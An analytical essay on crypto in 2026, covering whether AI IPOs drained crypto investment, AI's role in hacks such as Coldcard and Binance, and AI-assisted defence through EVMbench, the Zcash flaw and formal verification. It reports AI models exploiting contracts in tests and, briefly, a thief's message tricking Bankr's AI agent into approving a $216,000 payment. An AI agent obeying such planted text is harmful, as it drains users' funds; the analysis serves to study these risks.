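Research on small investors is mixed. JPMorgan analysts found that most of the shares these investors bought in 2026 were in AI and chip companies, according to Barchart's *Retail Investors Are Beating Wall Street Benchmarks With AI Stocks* (2026). The finding doesn't show what they sold to pay for those shares. The research firm Vanda found that small investors' net purchases of shares over four weeks had shrunk to 13 billion dollars, the lowest since the pandemic, and named crypto among the bets that might be drawing them away from the stock market. 段 (2026), in *散戶不玩標普500了？*, reported Vanda's finding in July, when AI shares were already popular.

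### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

The most dramatic case for the argument was Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). In an IPO, a company sells its shares to the public for the first time, and buyers need cash on a known date. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that eventually reached about 93.5 billion dollars. Bitcoin fell from above 87,000 dollars in late September to below 62,000 on the day of the listing. Investors withdrew a record 7.88 billion dollars from US crypto ETFs in November, including 6.20 billion from bitcoin funds, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Spot Crypto ETFs Record $7.88 Billion in November Outflows* (2026).

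Several people in crypto blamed the IPO. Brad Garlinghouse, chief executive of the crypto company Ripple, said that investors were selling coins to raise cash for it, and the analyst Michaël van de Poppe agreed. *Anthropic IPO and Bitcoin* (Reiner, 2026) reports that Matt Cole, chief executive of the investment company Strive, made the same connection. This explanation is comforting to people who sell or hold crypto, because investors who sold only to pay for shares might soon come back.

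Bitcoin had earlier fallen almost 29 percent in the weeks before the June listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business, and then recovered to above 80,000 dollars. June also set the previous monthly record for withdrawals from bitcoin ETFs, at 4.51 billion dollars. The two worst months for withdrawals both included an enormous IPO by a company involved in AI, which hints at a link, but two cases are few, and June had other explanations. Greg Cipolaro, head of research at the bitcoin company NYDIG, thought no single development was enough to cause the decline but that several together helped explain it, according to LeoDex's *Bitcoin Slide Reflects Multiple Headwinds, Not Single Catalyst*. ForkLog (2026) reported that NYDIG's list included a small but unsettling sale by one of bitcoin's most committed corporate buyers and fears that quantum computers could break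 bitcoin's cryptography.

CryptoPotato's *Was Anthropic's IPO the Real Reason Behind Bitcoin's November Crash?* compared the dates and found that they fit the theory poorly. By the time Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, bitcoin had already lost about $7,300 of the roughly $25,000 it would eventually lose. But investors had known for months that an IPO was coming, which weakens this evidence. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin faces a Wall Street test* had reported Anthropic's confidential filing in June and warned that the AI listings would compete with bitcoin for the same money.

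Bitcoin's later falls are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI drew money away from crypto, because they followed bad news for AI. Bitcoin lost about 5,000 dollars in one day shortly after the US midterm elections, in which voters rejected data centres in most of the places that voted on them. It lost another 10,300 dollars in the three days after the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned on 11 November. Those four days account for about 60 percent of the whole decline. If investors had been leaving crypto because AI looked more attractive, the bad news should have helped bitcoin, but they seem to have sold both.

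Tom Lee, chairman of BitMine, which holds ether, had described how this can happen. When chip shares fall, so do the stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan, where many people also own crypto, and investors there sell coins to reduce their risk. Crypto prices can therefore fall when AI does badly as well as when it does well. The link between the two harms crypto here, but it doesn't divert money to AI, since investors are pulling out of both.

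Interest rates are a simpler explanation. US inflation was 3.8 percent in October on the measure the central bank watches most closely, and investors expected rates to stay high or rise. Reiner thought the inflation data and the odds of a rate change explained the slide better than the IPO did. Daodu (2026), in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really Why Bitcoin Is Crashing?*, also gave more weight to rates and ETF withdrawals. But the withdrawals are a form of selling, so they don't explain why investors sold.

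The next day Daodu (2026), in *Anthropic and Bitcoin Are Both Falling*, pointed out that Anthropic's shares and bitcoin were dropping together, which would not happen if investors were simply switching from one to the other. Investors could still have sold bitcoin earlier to raise cash for the IPO, because Anthropic keeps that money whatever its shares do afterwards. The withdrawals after the listing are stronger evidence, since investors who needed cash for the IPO had no reason to keep selling once it was over, unless they were now buying Anthropic's shares on the stock market. Bitcoin ETFs lost another 1.64 billion dollars in the week of 23 November (HedgeCo.Net, *U.S. Spot Bitcoin ETFs Shed $1.64 Billion in Thanksgiving Week*, 2026).

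The amounts don't match well either. Even if every dollar that left crypto ETFs in November went into Anthropic, it would have paid for only about 8 percent of the offering. Before the SpaceX listing, CryptoRank pointed out that US money market funds, which hold cash in safe short-term loans, contained about 8 trillion dollars, so investors had plenty to draw on without selling coins. Still, a few billion dollars of sales can lower bitcoin's price considerably, even if that is a small sum for Anthropic. CoinTurk's *Halka arzlar bitti, Bitcoin'e para döndü mü?* noted that nobody had confirmed where the withdrawn money went. Arthur Hayes, co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, rejected the theory altogether and expected a strong listing to lift bitcoin too.

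Some investors probably sold coins to buy Anthropic shares. But the dates, the joint falls and the continued withdrawals suggest that most of November's decline came from investors pulling out of risky investments in general.

### What AI brings in

AI also brings money to crypto, which offsets at least part of any it has taken. The clearest gains have gone to miners, the companies whose computers do bitcoin's proof of work. They own or lease sites with large supplies of electricity, which AI companies badly need.

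TeraWulf, which built its business on mining, signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic in July 2026 that it expects to bring in about $19 billion, an average of $950 million a year. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) reports that Bitcoin miners worldwide were then earning about $28.5 million a day from mining, which is $10.4 billion a year. The lease would therefore bring in about 9 percent as much each year as all Bitcoin miners were earning from mining. The less efficient mining machines were breaking even or losing money at the time.

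Galaxy, which tracks venture investment in crypto and names AI as a competitor for that money, has made the same move and earns a growing part of its own income from AI. In the third quarter of 2026, its data centres earned 79 million dollars in adjusted gross profit, compared with 71 million from its trading, lending and other digital asset services, according to Galaxy (2026). It leases its Texas site to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Galaxy expects its leases to bring in 800 to 850 million dollars a year by the end of 2027, as The Block reported in *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit* (2026).

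This income helps the companies and their shareholders more than it helps crypto. It pays for new protocols or adds buyers for a coin only if the companies choose to spend it that way. Building for AI also takes capital. Galaxy borrowed 3.5 billion dollars to build the next part of its Texas site, more than 75% of what all crypto companies raised from venture investors that quarter. Lenders might never have offered that money for a crypto project, but Galaxy still put its effort and credit into AI.

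The bitcoin network could also become less secure if miners switch their sites to AI. Anyone with more than half of the network's computing power could reverse recent payments, so its security depends on how much it would cost to outdo the honest miners. When miners leave, the network automatically makes its puzzles easier, so blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes and the remaining miners earn more per machine. That draws some miners back and limits the loss. But if AI companies keep outbidding miners for electricity, computing power may settle at a lower level, and an attacker would then need fewer machines to overpower the network. A fall in bitcoin's price has a similar effect, so a drop in computing power would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

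Payments by AI agents are a more speculative gain. Agents would probably pay mostly in stablecoins, which track the dollar and are backed by reserves their issuers hold. Raw transaction counts are a poor measure of this business because they include tests. A developer testing a program might have a thousand agents send each other a cent, creating a thousand payments that involve no customers. Useful figures would exclude tests, transfers between wallets with the same owner, and trading by bots that used crypto long before they were called agents.

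Even real payments earn issuers and networks much less than their face value. Suppose agents spend a billion dollars a year on data and computing, and each token stays in a wallet for a week before its owner cashes it in. The issuer then holds an average of about 19 million dollars in reserves for these payments, which earns less than 800,000 dollars a year at 4 percent interest. The networks also collect some fees. Agent payments would have to become enormous, or agents would have to keep large balances, to make up for a shortfall of even one billion dollars in investment.

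In 2025, about 40% of the venture capital invested in crypto companies went to firms that were also building AI products. AI may be helping crypto raise money, because investors will back a company that offers both, but it is equally possible that crypto companies now have to spend part of their money on AI to attract investors.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as building AI. An exchange that adds an AI trading tool, as Phemex did, may qualify even if nearly all its income comes from trading fees. Galaxy uses a narrower test that puts each company in a single category. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI category ranked below wallets, which drew about $270 million, so AI received less than 7 percent of the quarter's total. Companies whose main business combines crypto and AI are still a small part of the industry.

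### Evidence that would establish diversion

The totals for venture capital, ETFs and trading don't show whether the same investors moved money from crypto to AI. Account records would be stronger evidence, since brokers that offer both coins and shares could count how many customers sold coins to buy shares within a few days, and how many did the reverse. Public filings could provide a partial answer, because large US investment managers must report their holdings of listed shares and ETFs every quarter. The reports due in February 2027 will list what they held at the end of December. If the managers that cut their bitcoin funds most were also the largest buyers of Anthropic shares, that would strengthen the case that AI drew money from crypto, though these reports leave out small investors and anything bought and sold within the quarter.

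An oversubscribed IPO would allow a better test, because some investors who sell crypto to buy shares would receive fewer than they ordered. If those investors bought their coins back while investors whose orders were filled stayed out of crypto, interest rates would be unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups faced the same rates.

For venture capital, researchers would need to know how pension funds, endowments and other backers divided their money before and after they began investing in AI. They could compare those backers with similar ones that stayed out of AI. If both groups cut their crypto investments by the same amount, AI was probably not the reason. If only the AI investors cut back, the difference would be an estimate of how much money crypto had lost to AI.

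## Whether AI has made attacks on crypto worse

An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success times the sum at stake exceeds its cost, so cheaper attacks make smaller targets worth robbing. If AI has made attacks cheaper, there should be more thefts, and the typical theft should be smaller. Code exploits, meaning thefts that use a flaw in a program, should account for most of the increase, because a model can search public code by itself, while stealing a company's keys still takes weeks of work targeting its staff and computers. The largest thefts should change less, because a protocol holding 300 million dollars was already worth attacking.

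### More thefts in the first half of 2026

Thieves carried out 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). TRM, a company that traces stolen coins, had never recorded so many in six months. Smart contract exploits made up 125 of the 207 and accounted for most of the increase. The amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million.

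The security firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents and $1.1 billion in losses in the first half of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026). It found 18 incidents in January and 57 in June. Nearly four in five incidents were attacks on code, but thieves took about $790 million by misusing privileged keys, which control a whole protocol or a company's wallets. The four largest thefts totaled $707 million. The other 200 or so totaled about $358 million, according to Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026).

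CertiK (2026) counted 344 incidents, against 345 a year earlier. That total includes phishing, which fell from 132 incidents to 63, but all other incidents rose by about a third, from 213 to 281. Both firms found more attacks of the kind that AI should make easier, but CertiK's increase was far smaller than TRM's.

CertiK put losses at 1.32 billion dollars, down 47 percent. The fall is due to the theft of 1.45 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. CertiK noted that losses rose by about 28 percent if Bybit is excluded. But that comparison leaves out the largest theft of 2025 while still counting the largest of 2026. If both are excluded, losses were unchanged at about 1.02 billion dollars in each half-year.

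Counts of crypto hacks in the first half of 2026 also vary with the definition used. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), written for the tracing company Global Ledger, lists 224 publicly disclosed hacks. The audit firm Quill Audits counted 87, all in DeFi, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

| Firm | Incidents, January–June 2026 | Losses |
|---|---|---|
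| Quill Audits (DeFi only) | 87 | $0.94 billion |
| TRM Labs | 207 | $0.97 billion |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion |
| Global Ledger | 224 | $1.32 billion |
| CertiK (includes phishing) | 344 | $1.32 billion |

Firms have to decide whether deceiving an individual counts as a hack, how small a theft is worth listing, whether several attacks on one target count as one incident, and what price to use for the stolen coins. Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, published the same two totals as TRM, so its figures are probably not a separate count. All of these firms sell security or tracing services, and frightening numbers help their sales. That is a reason to trust changes within one firm's series more than any single total, though a firm that gets better at spotting thefts will also report more of them.

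TRM's record for 2026 is lower than an earlier count by SlowMist, another security firm. SlowMist counted 223 incidents in the first half of 2024 and 121 in the first half of 2025, according to CryptoRank (2025). If SlowMist is right that early 2025 was unusually quiet, part of the rise since then is a return to an earlier level.

The evidence on the size of the typical theft is thinner but fits the prediction. CertiK's median loss fell by about a third, from $204,614 in the second quarter of 2024 (*Hack3D Q2+H1 Report*, 2024) to $138,703 in the first half of 2026. The average barely changed, from $3.74 million to $3.82 million, because a few enormous thefts dominate it. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a quarter against a half-year two years later, and the mix of phishing and hacking also changed in between.

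### The rest of 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took more than 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It was the biggest theft in crypto's history and more than six times what TRM had counted for the first half of the year. According to Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026), TRM's total for the year then stood at a record 8.7 billion dollars in 325 incidents, and North Korea was responsible for about 85 percent of the money.

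Incidents seem to have become less frequent after June. Subtracting the first half's 207 incidents from the total leaves 118. These cover at least four months, because the total includes the Binance theft, so there were at most about 30 incidents a month, compared with 41 a month in the second quarter. TRM may still add thefts that it learns about late, but these figures don't fit a steadily accelerating wave of AI attacks.

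Some people had expected an epidemic of AI-driven hacks. In May, after a month in which thieves stole about $630 million, Manuel Aráoz, the founder of the security company OpenZeppelin, declared "all of DeFi unsafe". By July the attacks seemed to have slowed, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), though the title describes the fears as overstated only "for now".

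November's losses were closer to normal. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses, including $207.6 million from eleven wallet breaches. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that PeckShield counted almost the same total across 64 hacks, and that the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa lost about half of it.

DeFi's losses in the first half of the year were not unusual relative to the money at risk. The research firm Pigi Finance estimated that protocol exploits have cost DeFi 3.37 percent of its assets a year over five years, according to Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year*. Quill's figure of $935 million in six months would be an annual rate of about 1.4 percent, based on the $130 billion sector size in Bloomberg's May headline. The comparison is rough because the two firms define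 losses differently, but it does not suggest that DeFi had become more dangerous per dollar than in the recent past.

### AI agents tested on real contracts

The counts cannot show how thieves found the flaws they used, but controlled tests provide strong evidence that AI models can find such flaws.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a test of ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each model worked on a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood before each theft, and passed if its program made a profit. Together, the models successfully attacked 51 percent of the contracts. Because some models may have remembered published accounts of the thefts, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after March 2025. The three best models successfully attacked 19 of those, taking $4.6 million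 in simulated funds.

Those contracts all had a flaw, though, and a real thief doesn't know in advance which contracts are flawed. So the researchers also had two models search 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated thefts. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, for one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.

Two of the 2,849 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 0.07 percent. At 1.22 dollars an attempt, a target must hold about 1,740 dollars to be worth searching for. The search made a profit of only 218 dollars, before counting labor and the trouble of laundering the money. In late 2025, a blind search by AI roughly broke even, but the targets were far too small to interest a skilled human attacker.

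The models soon improved. In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test based on serious flaws that auditors had found in real projects. When asked to carry out thefts in a sealed environment, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 percent, while GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 32 percent. AI companies have since replaced both models, so these scores probably understate how capable the models available to thieves are now.

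Researchers at zkSecurity say that AI-assisted bug finding "stopped feeling like an interesting experiment" in their own work toward the end of 2025. They think the cost of finding and exploiting flaws is falling exponentially, and that thefts from smaller projects are rising as a result. This is their judgement as specialists, and they have no comparison group without AI.

If searching is so cheap, the low number of thefts (a few hundred) may be due to a small supply of easy targets. The first thief to exploit a flawed contract takes everything, so a cheap new search method could produce a burst of thefts and then a lull. The slower pace after June is consistent with that, but also with thieves having used AI much less than people feared.

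### The Coldcard theft

In late July 2026, thieves began emptying the bitcoin wallets of people who used Coldcard, a small device made by the Canadian company Coinkite that keeps private keys offline. Over four waves, they took about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026). They took more than half of the bitcoin in 41 minutes.

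They never touched the devices. When an owner sets up a Coldcard, it creates a random recovery phrase, a list of words from which software can regenerate the private keys. The phrase has to be random, and Coldcard contained a chip that produced true randomness. But a March 2021 update introduced an error in how two pieces of software fitted together, which made the device draw most of its numbers from a simple program instead. On the older models, that program started from little more than the device's serial number and clock.

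This shrank the number of possible phrases. Coinkite aimed for 128 bits of randomness, or 2^128 possibilities, a 39-digit number. It estimated that the worst affected models had about 40 bits, or roughly a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. Block, a payments company that also makes a bitcoin wallet, reached a similar upper limit for those models in its analysis, *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, and thought the true number could be far lower.

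Many people in the industry concluded that AI had found the flaw. Bitcoin Magazine's *Coinkite Releases Fixed Firmware After Coldcard Bug* (2026) called AI involvement likely in its headline. The claim comes largely from Coinkite, which wrote in *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) that its code had always been public, "so we have to assume that someone used AI" to review it. This was an assumption, and Coinkite offered no evidence about the thief. The explanation also reflects better on Coinkite than the alternative, that a criminal without AI read its code more carefully than the company had.

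Coinkite's experience with AI suggests the opposite. A few weeks before the theft, it ran one of the best available models over its code and found nothing serious. It tested several more afterwards, and Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* reports that Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 all missed the flaw.

Other people got the opposite result. Bitcoin Magazine's *The End of the Closed-Source Era Is at Hand*, a guest article by the Wyoming official Colin Crossman, says that researchers had shown several leading models finding the flaw in minutes from a single prompt. Both accounts can be true, because the mistake lay where two separate components met, and a model that examined each one alone would probably miss it. The researchers also knew by then that the random numbers were at fault, which made it much easier to ask the right question. Block's engineers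 and others traced the cause the day they began investigating, after nobody had reported it for five years.

The timing is the best argument that AI was involved. The flaw had been in public code since 2021, and the thefts came in the summer when models became good at finding such flaws. But thieves have found similar flaws without AI. In 2023, thieves emptied wallets made with another bitcoin program that used too little randomness, before researchers had made the flaw public. The Coldcard thief may have known about the flaw for years and waited while more people put money into affected wallets.

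Galaxy estimated the size of the theft from the pattern of transactions, and nobody had publicly matched a drained address to a seed phrase from a faulty device, according to eSecurity Planet's *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft*. In *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, wublock warned against adding the 594 bitcoin first reported stolen to the later totals, which already include them.

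An arrest could settle whether the Coldcard thief used AI. In September, crypto.jobs' *FBI May Have Lead on Coldcard Hacker* (2026) reported that Block's engineers had traced the thief's activity to a paid account at a company that sells blockchain data. If investigators identify the account holder and seize their computer, they may learn whether that person asked an AI model about Coldcard's code.

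### Where most of the money went

Even if AI had found every code flaw that thieves exploited in the first half of 2026, it would explain only a small part of the losses. CertiK counted 204 thefts through flawed code, which cost 152 million dollars, less than 12 percent of the total losses it recorded. In TRM's data, thefts through compromised keys, staff accounts and other infrastructure made up about 15 percent of incidents and 76 percent of the money stolen.

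Two thefts in April dominate those figures. On 1 April thieves took about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana blockchain. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports Drift's announcement that an attacker had rapidly taken over the powers of its Security Council, a small group that can make administrative changes to the protocol. The attack involved durable nonces, a Solana feature that lets someone sign a transaction now and submit it much later. The contracts executed the transactions because they carried the administrators' signatures. Observers suspected social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or approval.

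A little over two weeks later, KelpDAO lost about 292 million dollars through a bridge, a system that moves assets between blockchains by locking them on one and issuing them on another. A bridge relies on outside servers for information about what has happened on the other chain, and CertiK attributes the theft to a compromise of such a server. The thieves got a forged message through, and the bridge released coins it should have kept. Neither an audit of only KelpDAO's contracts nor a mathematical proof that they were correct would have prevented this.

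TRM attributes both thefts to North Korea, and in May it told Bloomberg that the attackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. Bloomberg Government reported that the leap in sophistication alarmed experts. Sophistication is weak evidence of AI here, because North Korea's hackers were already the most successful thieves in crypto. They took about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, more than twice as much as in the same months of 2026. TRM's own review of the first half of 2026 describes the April thefts as state-directed operations and does not mention AI.

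OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states as fact that AI enabled the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. A machine wrote the summary from news coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The entry repeats an unverified claim, so it adds no evidence for TRM's suspicion.

The Binance theft also relied on deceiving an employee. North Korean hackers posing as recruiters for a fake company interviewed the employee twice, then sent a programming exercise that contained malicious software. The employee opened it on a work computer. Over the following months the hackers gained access to more of Binance's systems until they could approve payments, then took the money in about twenty minutes. According to Forbes BiH, they used an internal AI tool at Binance to reach other engineers and get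 access to the system that signs transactions.

This is the clearest link between AI and a very large theft in 2026, though the AI belonged to the victim, which is not the danger most people had in mind. The AI may only have saved the hackers time, since they already had a foothold and months to use it, or it may have given them access they could not have gained otherwise.

The pattern is old. Of the 100 thefts TRM has attributed to North Korea since 2022, only 13 used a flaw in code, and they brought in about 1 percent of the stolen money. If AI explains the record losses of 2026, it must be mostly because it has made it easier to deceive people and break into companies.

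### AI and deception

There is good evidence that criminals use AI to deceive people, but little evidence of how much more they steal because of it. Variola's experience of people using his likeness in video calls is typical of this evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to win and keep remote programming jobs, although they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without help. Such jobs earn wages for the North Korean state and can give it access to employers' systems.

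In February 2026 Mandiant, Google's investigative unit, described a North Korean operation against a crypto company. The victim reported seeing a fake video of another company's chief executive during a call. Mandiant could not recover evidence to confirm that AI was used. Investigators will often face this problem, because a fake call usually leaves no recording and an email written by a model looks like one written by a fluent person.

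CertiK found that phishing incidents fell by 52 percent in the first half of 2026. They should have risen if AI mainly helped criminals send more convincing messages to more people. Losses fell by only 11 percent, to 366 million dollars, so the average loss per incident rose from about 3.1 million dollars to 5.8 million. Four attacks accounted for roughly 85 percent of the losses. CertiK concluded that attackers had moved from mass campaigns to carefully chosen victims.

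AI could have caused that shift, since a model can research a rich target and imitate people the target trusts. But patient criminals can do the same without AI, and four attacks account for most of the losses, so the average depends heavily on chance. Counts like CertiK's also leave out many small frauds, because a person who loses $2,000 to a fake support agent may never report it. Variola worried most about retail users, and low-cost automated scams would mainly hurt the ones whose losses go uncounted.

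Recorded Future (2026), which studies cyber threats across all industries, found that attacks using AI became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to methods that already worked. The crypto security firm Beosin seems to see a similar mix, since its *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) covers both mass-produced AI phishing material and the recruitment scams that North Korea has used for years.

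### Other reasons for the rise

Thieves carried out more code exploits in early 2026 than a year before, and AI models can find and exploit flaws in contracts cheaply. Both facts are well measured, but the claim that AI caused the increase is an inference. It is reasonable because the models became good at this work shortly before the thefts increased, though other things changed too.

Variola had blamed higher prices for the thefts of 2025, but after the crash that October, the number of thefts rose even as the crypto that could be stolen was losing value. Higher prices therefore don't explain the increase, which rules out one of the main alternatives to the AI explanation, at least for this period.

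TRM attributes the rise in thefts to the growing number of targets. Thousands of protocols, tokens and contracts now exist, and each new one may contain a flaw. This growth would lead to many more thefts, most of them small, but the same pattern would appear if flaws had become easier to find. Separating the two explanations would require dividing the number of thefts by the number of contracts that held money. If that rate stayed the same, growth in the number of contracts would be enough to explain the rise.

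The age of the robbed contracts is more informative. CertiK found that a growing share were more than a year old. Cointelegraph reports CertiK's count of these older contracts as 73 in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. An old contract's code has usually stayed the same, which suggests that something changed on the attackers' side. Easier searching with AI would fit this pattern well, because a model can search thousands of neglected contracts that no specialist would spend a week on.

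Other explanations are also possible. Once a theft becomes public, other thieves can look for the same mistake elsewhere without AI. The bridge operator Verus suffered two thefts about two months apart, and Blockaid linked both to the same contract and type of flaw. The number of old contracts also grows every year, and teams that now use newer versions may no longer be watching them.

Better detection may explain some of the increase. Protos pointed out that AI tools also help researchers find suspicious transactions in blockchain data. A theft of 20,000 dollars that nobody would have noticed in 2024 may now appear in a security firm's count the same day. This matters most for the smallest thefts, which are also the ones that should increase according to the attack calculation. A count limited to thefts above a million dollars would be less affected, because losses of that size were already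 hard to miss.

New features also bring new mistakes. Blockaid identified four thefts through a recent change to Ethereum that lets a wallet hand control to a smart contract. It also described a theft in May in which someone wrote a message that tricked the AI agent of a service called Bankr into approving a payment of about $216,000. The thief didn't need an AI model to do this. As at Binance, the weakness was an AI system that a crypto company had chosen to use. Companies that connect more of these systems to their customers' money will give thieves more targets.

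## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Crypto teams can mostly use the same AI models as attackers, and they can search their code for flaws before release, when fixing one takes an afternoon and nobody loses savings. They also know what the code is supposed to do, which attackers have to work out. If nothing else mattered, making flaws easier to find would help defenders more than attackers.

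But the team has to fix every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one. If an AI review has a 90 percent chance of catching each flaw, it will catch all ten flaws in a contract only about 35 percent of the time. The team can repeat the review, but only until release if the contract is permanent. The auditor zkSecurity says in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that a three-year-old audit is now almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed since.

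A thief can also check whether an attack works by trying it on a private copy of the blockchain and seeing if the simulated balance goes up. A model can therefore make a thousand bad guesses, and the thief pays only for the computing time. Defenders have no equivalent check, because an empty report may mean that the code is sound or that the model missed something. False alarms are also a bigger burden for defenders, since somebody has to read each one. zkSecurity says that bug bounty programmes are filling up with AI-written reports, some valuable and many worthless, and that closing such programmes is becoming normal. Closing them also shuts out people who have found real bugs.

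Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, either. THORChain, a protocol for trading coins across blockchains, lost $10.8 million in May 2026 through an already known weakness in its signing method. A month later, attackers twice took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a privacy service that its developers had retired.

### Finding, repairing and exploiting flaws

The EVMbench test measures how well models find and repair flaws as well as how well they exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them open competitions in which reviewers search a project's code for rewards. It sets three tasks:

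- Detect: the model reviews a project's code, and its score is the share of the human auditors' findings that it also finds.
- Patch: the model edits the code so that the known attack fails while the program still does its job.
- Exploit: the model attacks a contract on a private blockchain and has to drain its funds.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the launch scores side by side.

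| Task | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 72% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

The launch version included 120 flaws. OpenAI's page now lists 71.0 percent for exploiting flaws. Newer models would probably do better at all three tasks.

The percentages that seem to put attackers far ahead don't cover the same flaws. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the patch and exploit tasks use smaller sets than the detect task. The detect grader also gives no credit for real flaws that the human auditors missed. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Four of 120 is too few to close the gap, but OpenZeppelin, which sells audits, also criticized the test's methods.

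Some of the gap arises because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. OpenAI found that models do best when the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the funds are drained. When asked to list every flaw, they sometimes stopped after finding one.

Defenders can also use the exploit skill. A team that tells a model to rob the team's own unreleased contract gives it the same clear goal a thief would. Each successful attack confirms a flaw without further checking, and human programmers can then fix it. The 71 percent is therefore also a rough measure of how often a careful team could learn of a flaw in time. It is less informative about teams that never run the test, or about contracts already in use.

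### The Zcash flaw

The most striking defensive success of 2026 involved Zcash, a coin designed to hide who pays whom and how much. Its newest private pool, Orchard, relies on zero-knowledge proofs. A set of equations called a circuit defines what each proof must establish. If an equation is missing, the network can accept proofs of false statements.

*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April to look for flaws before criminals found them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used the model to examine the Orchard circuit, and on 29 May he found that a missing constraint let someone feed false inputs into a multiplication and still pass the check. With the model's help, he wrote a working attack that created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit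 coins on a test network. Developers deployed a fix within days.

The flaw had been there since May 2022, and some of the world's best cryptographers had missed it. Its discovery supports Buterin's view that defenders can use AI to clear out old mistakes. But finding it took an expert with custom tools who was paid to look in the right place. He found it the day after the model came out, and anyone else with access to the model had the same opportunity.

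Because Orchard hides amounts, cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone counterfeited coins before the repair. Wilcox and colleagues think this is unlikely because few people had the skill. Shielded Labs has proposed moving all the coins through a checkpoint that would expose any excess.

The auditing firm zkSecurity says its AI tools quickly and fairly reliably found real flaws in a cryptographic library from the internet company Cloudflare and in several other projects, although they missed some that the firm found later. The year's first two known attacks on live zero-knowledge circuits exploited a setup mistake that an AI tool would have caught with a very simple prompt. Audits usually don't cover that setup step. In one case, friendly hackers rescued about $1.5 million before malicious hackers could take it.

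### How a proof about a program works

An AI review can miss the last flaw, which is why Buterin puts his hope in formal verification. In a small example, simplified from Park's *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, the aim is to prove that sending tokens never creates or destroys any.

1. Specification. Somebody writes down the property: for every possible set of balances, every sender, every receiver and every amount, if a transfer succeeds, the balances add up to the same total afterwards as before.

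2. Program. The transfer stops if the sender has less than the amount. Otherwise it subtracts the amount from the sender's balance, then reads the receiver's balance as it now stands and adds the amount.

3. Proof. Call the total S and the amount a. If the sender and the receiver are different people, only two balances change, and the new total is S − a + a, which is S. If they are the same person, with balance b, it goes to b − a and then back to b, so the total is again S.

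4. Machine check. A program such as Lean goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

The case where people pay themselves can hide a real flaw. Suppose the program read both balances at the start. If someone with 100 tokens sent herself 10, the program would first set her balance to 90, then replace it with 110 because it would add the 10 to her old balance. She could repeat this forever. A million test transfers between different people would never reveal the problem, but the proof fails at once because the total comes out as S + a.

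The opening check also matters because balances in Park's model are whole numbers that cannot drop below zero. Without the check, a person with 3 tokens could send 10 and end with none while the receiver gained 10, creating 7 new tokens.

Park had an AI agent write the proof, which takes about sixty lines to show that transferring, creating and destroying tokens all keep the recorded supply equal to the sum of the balances. Park doesn't read most of these proofs. If the model makes a mistake or invents a step, Lean rejects the proof, so the human only has to check that the theorem is the right one.

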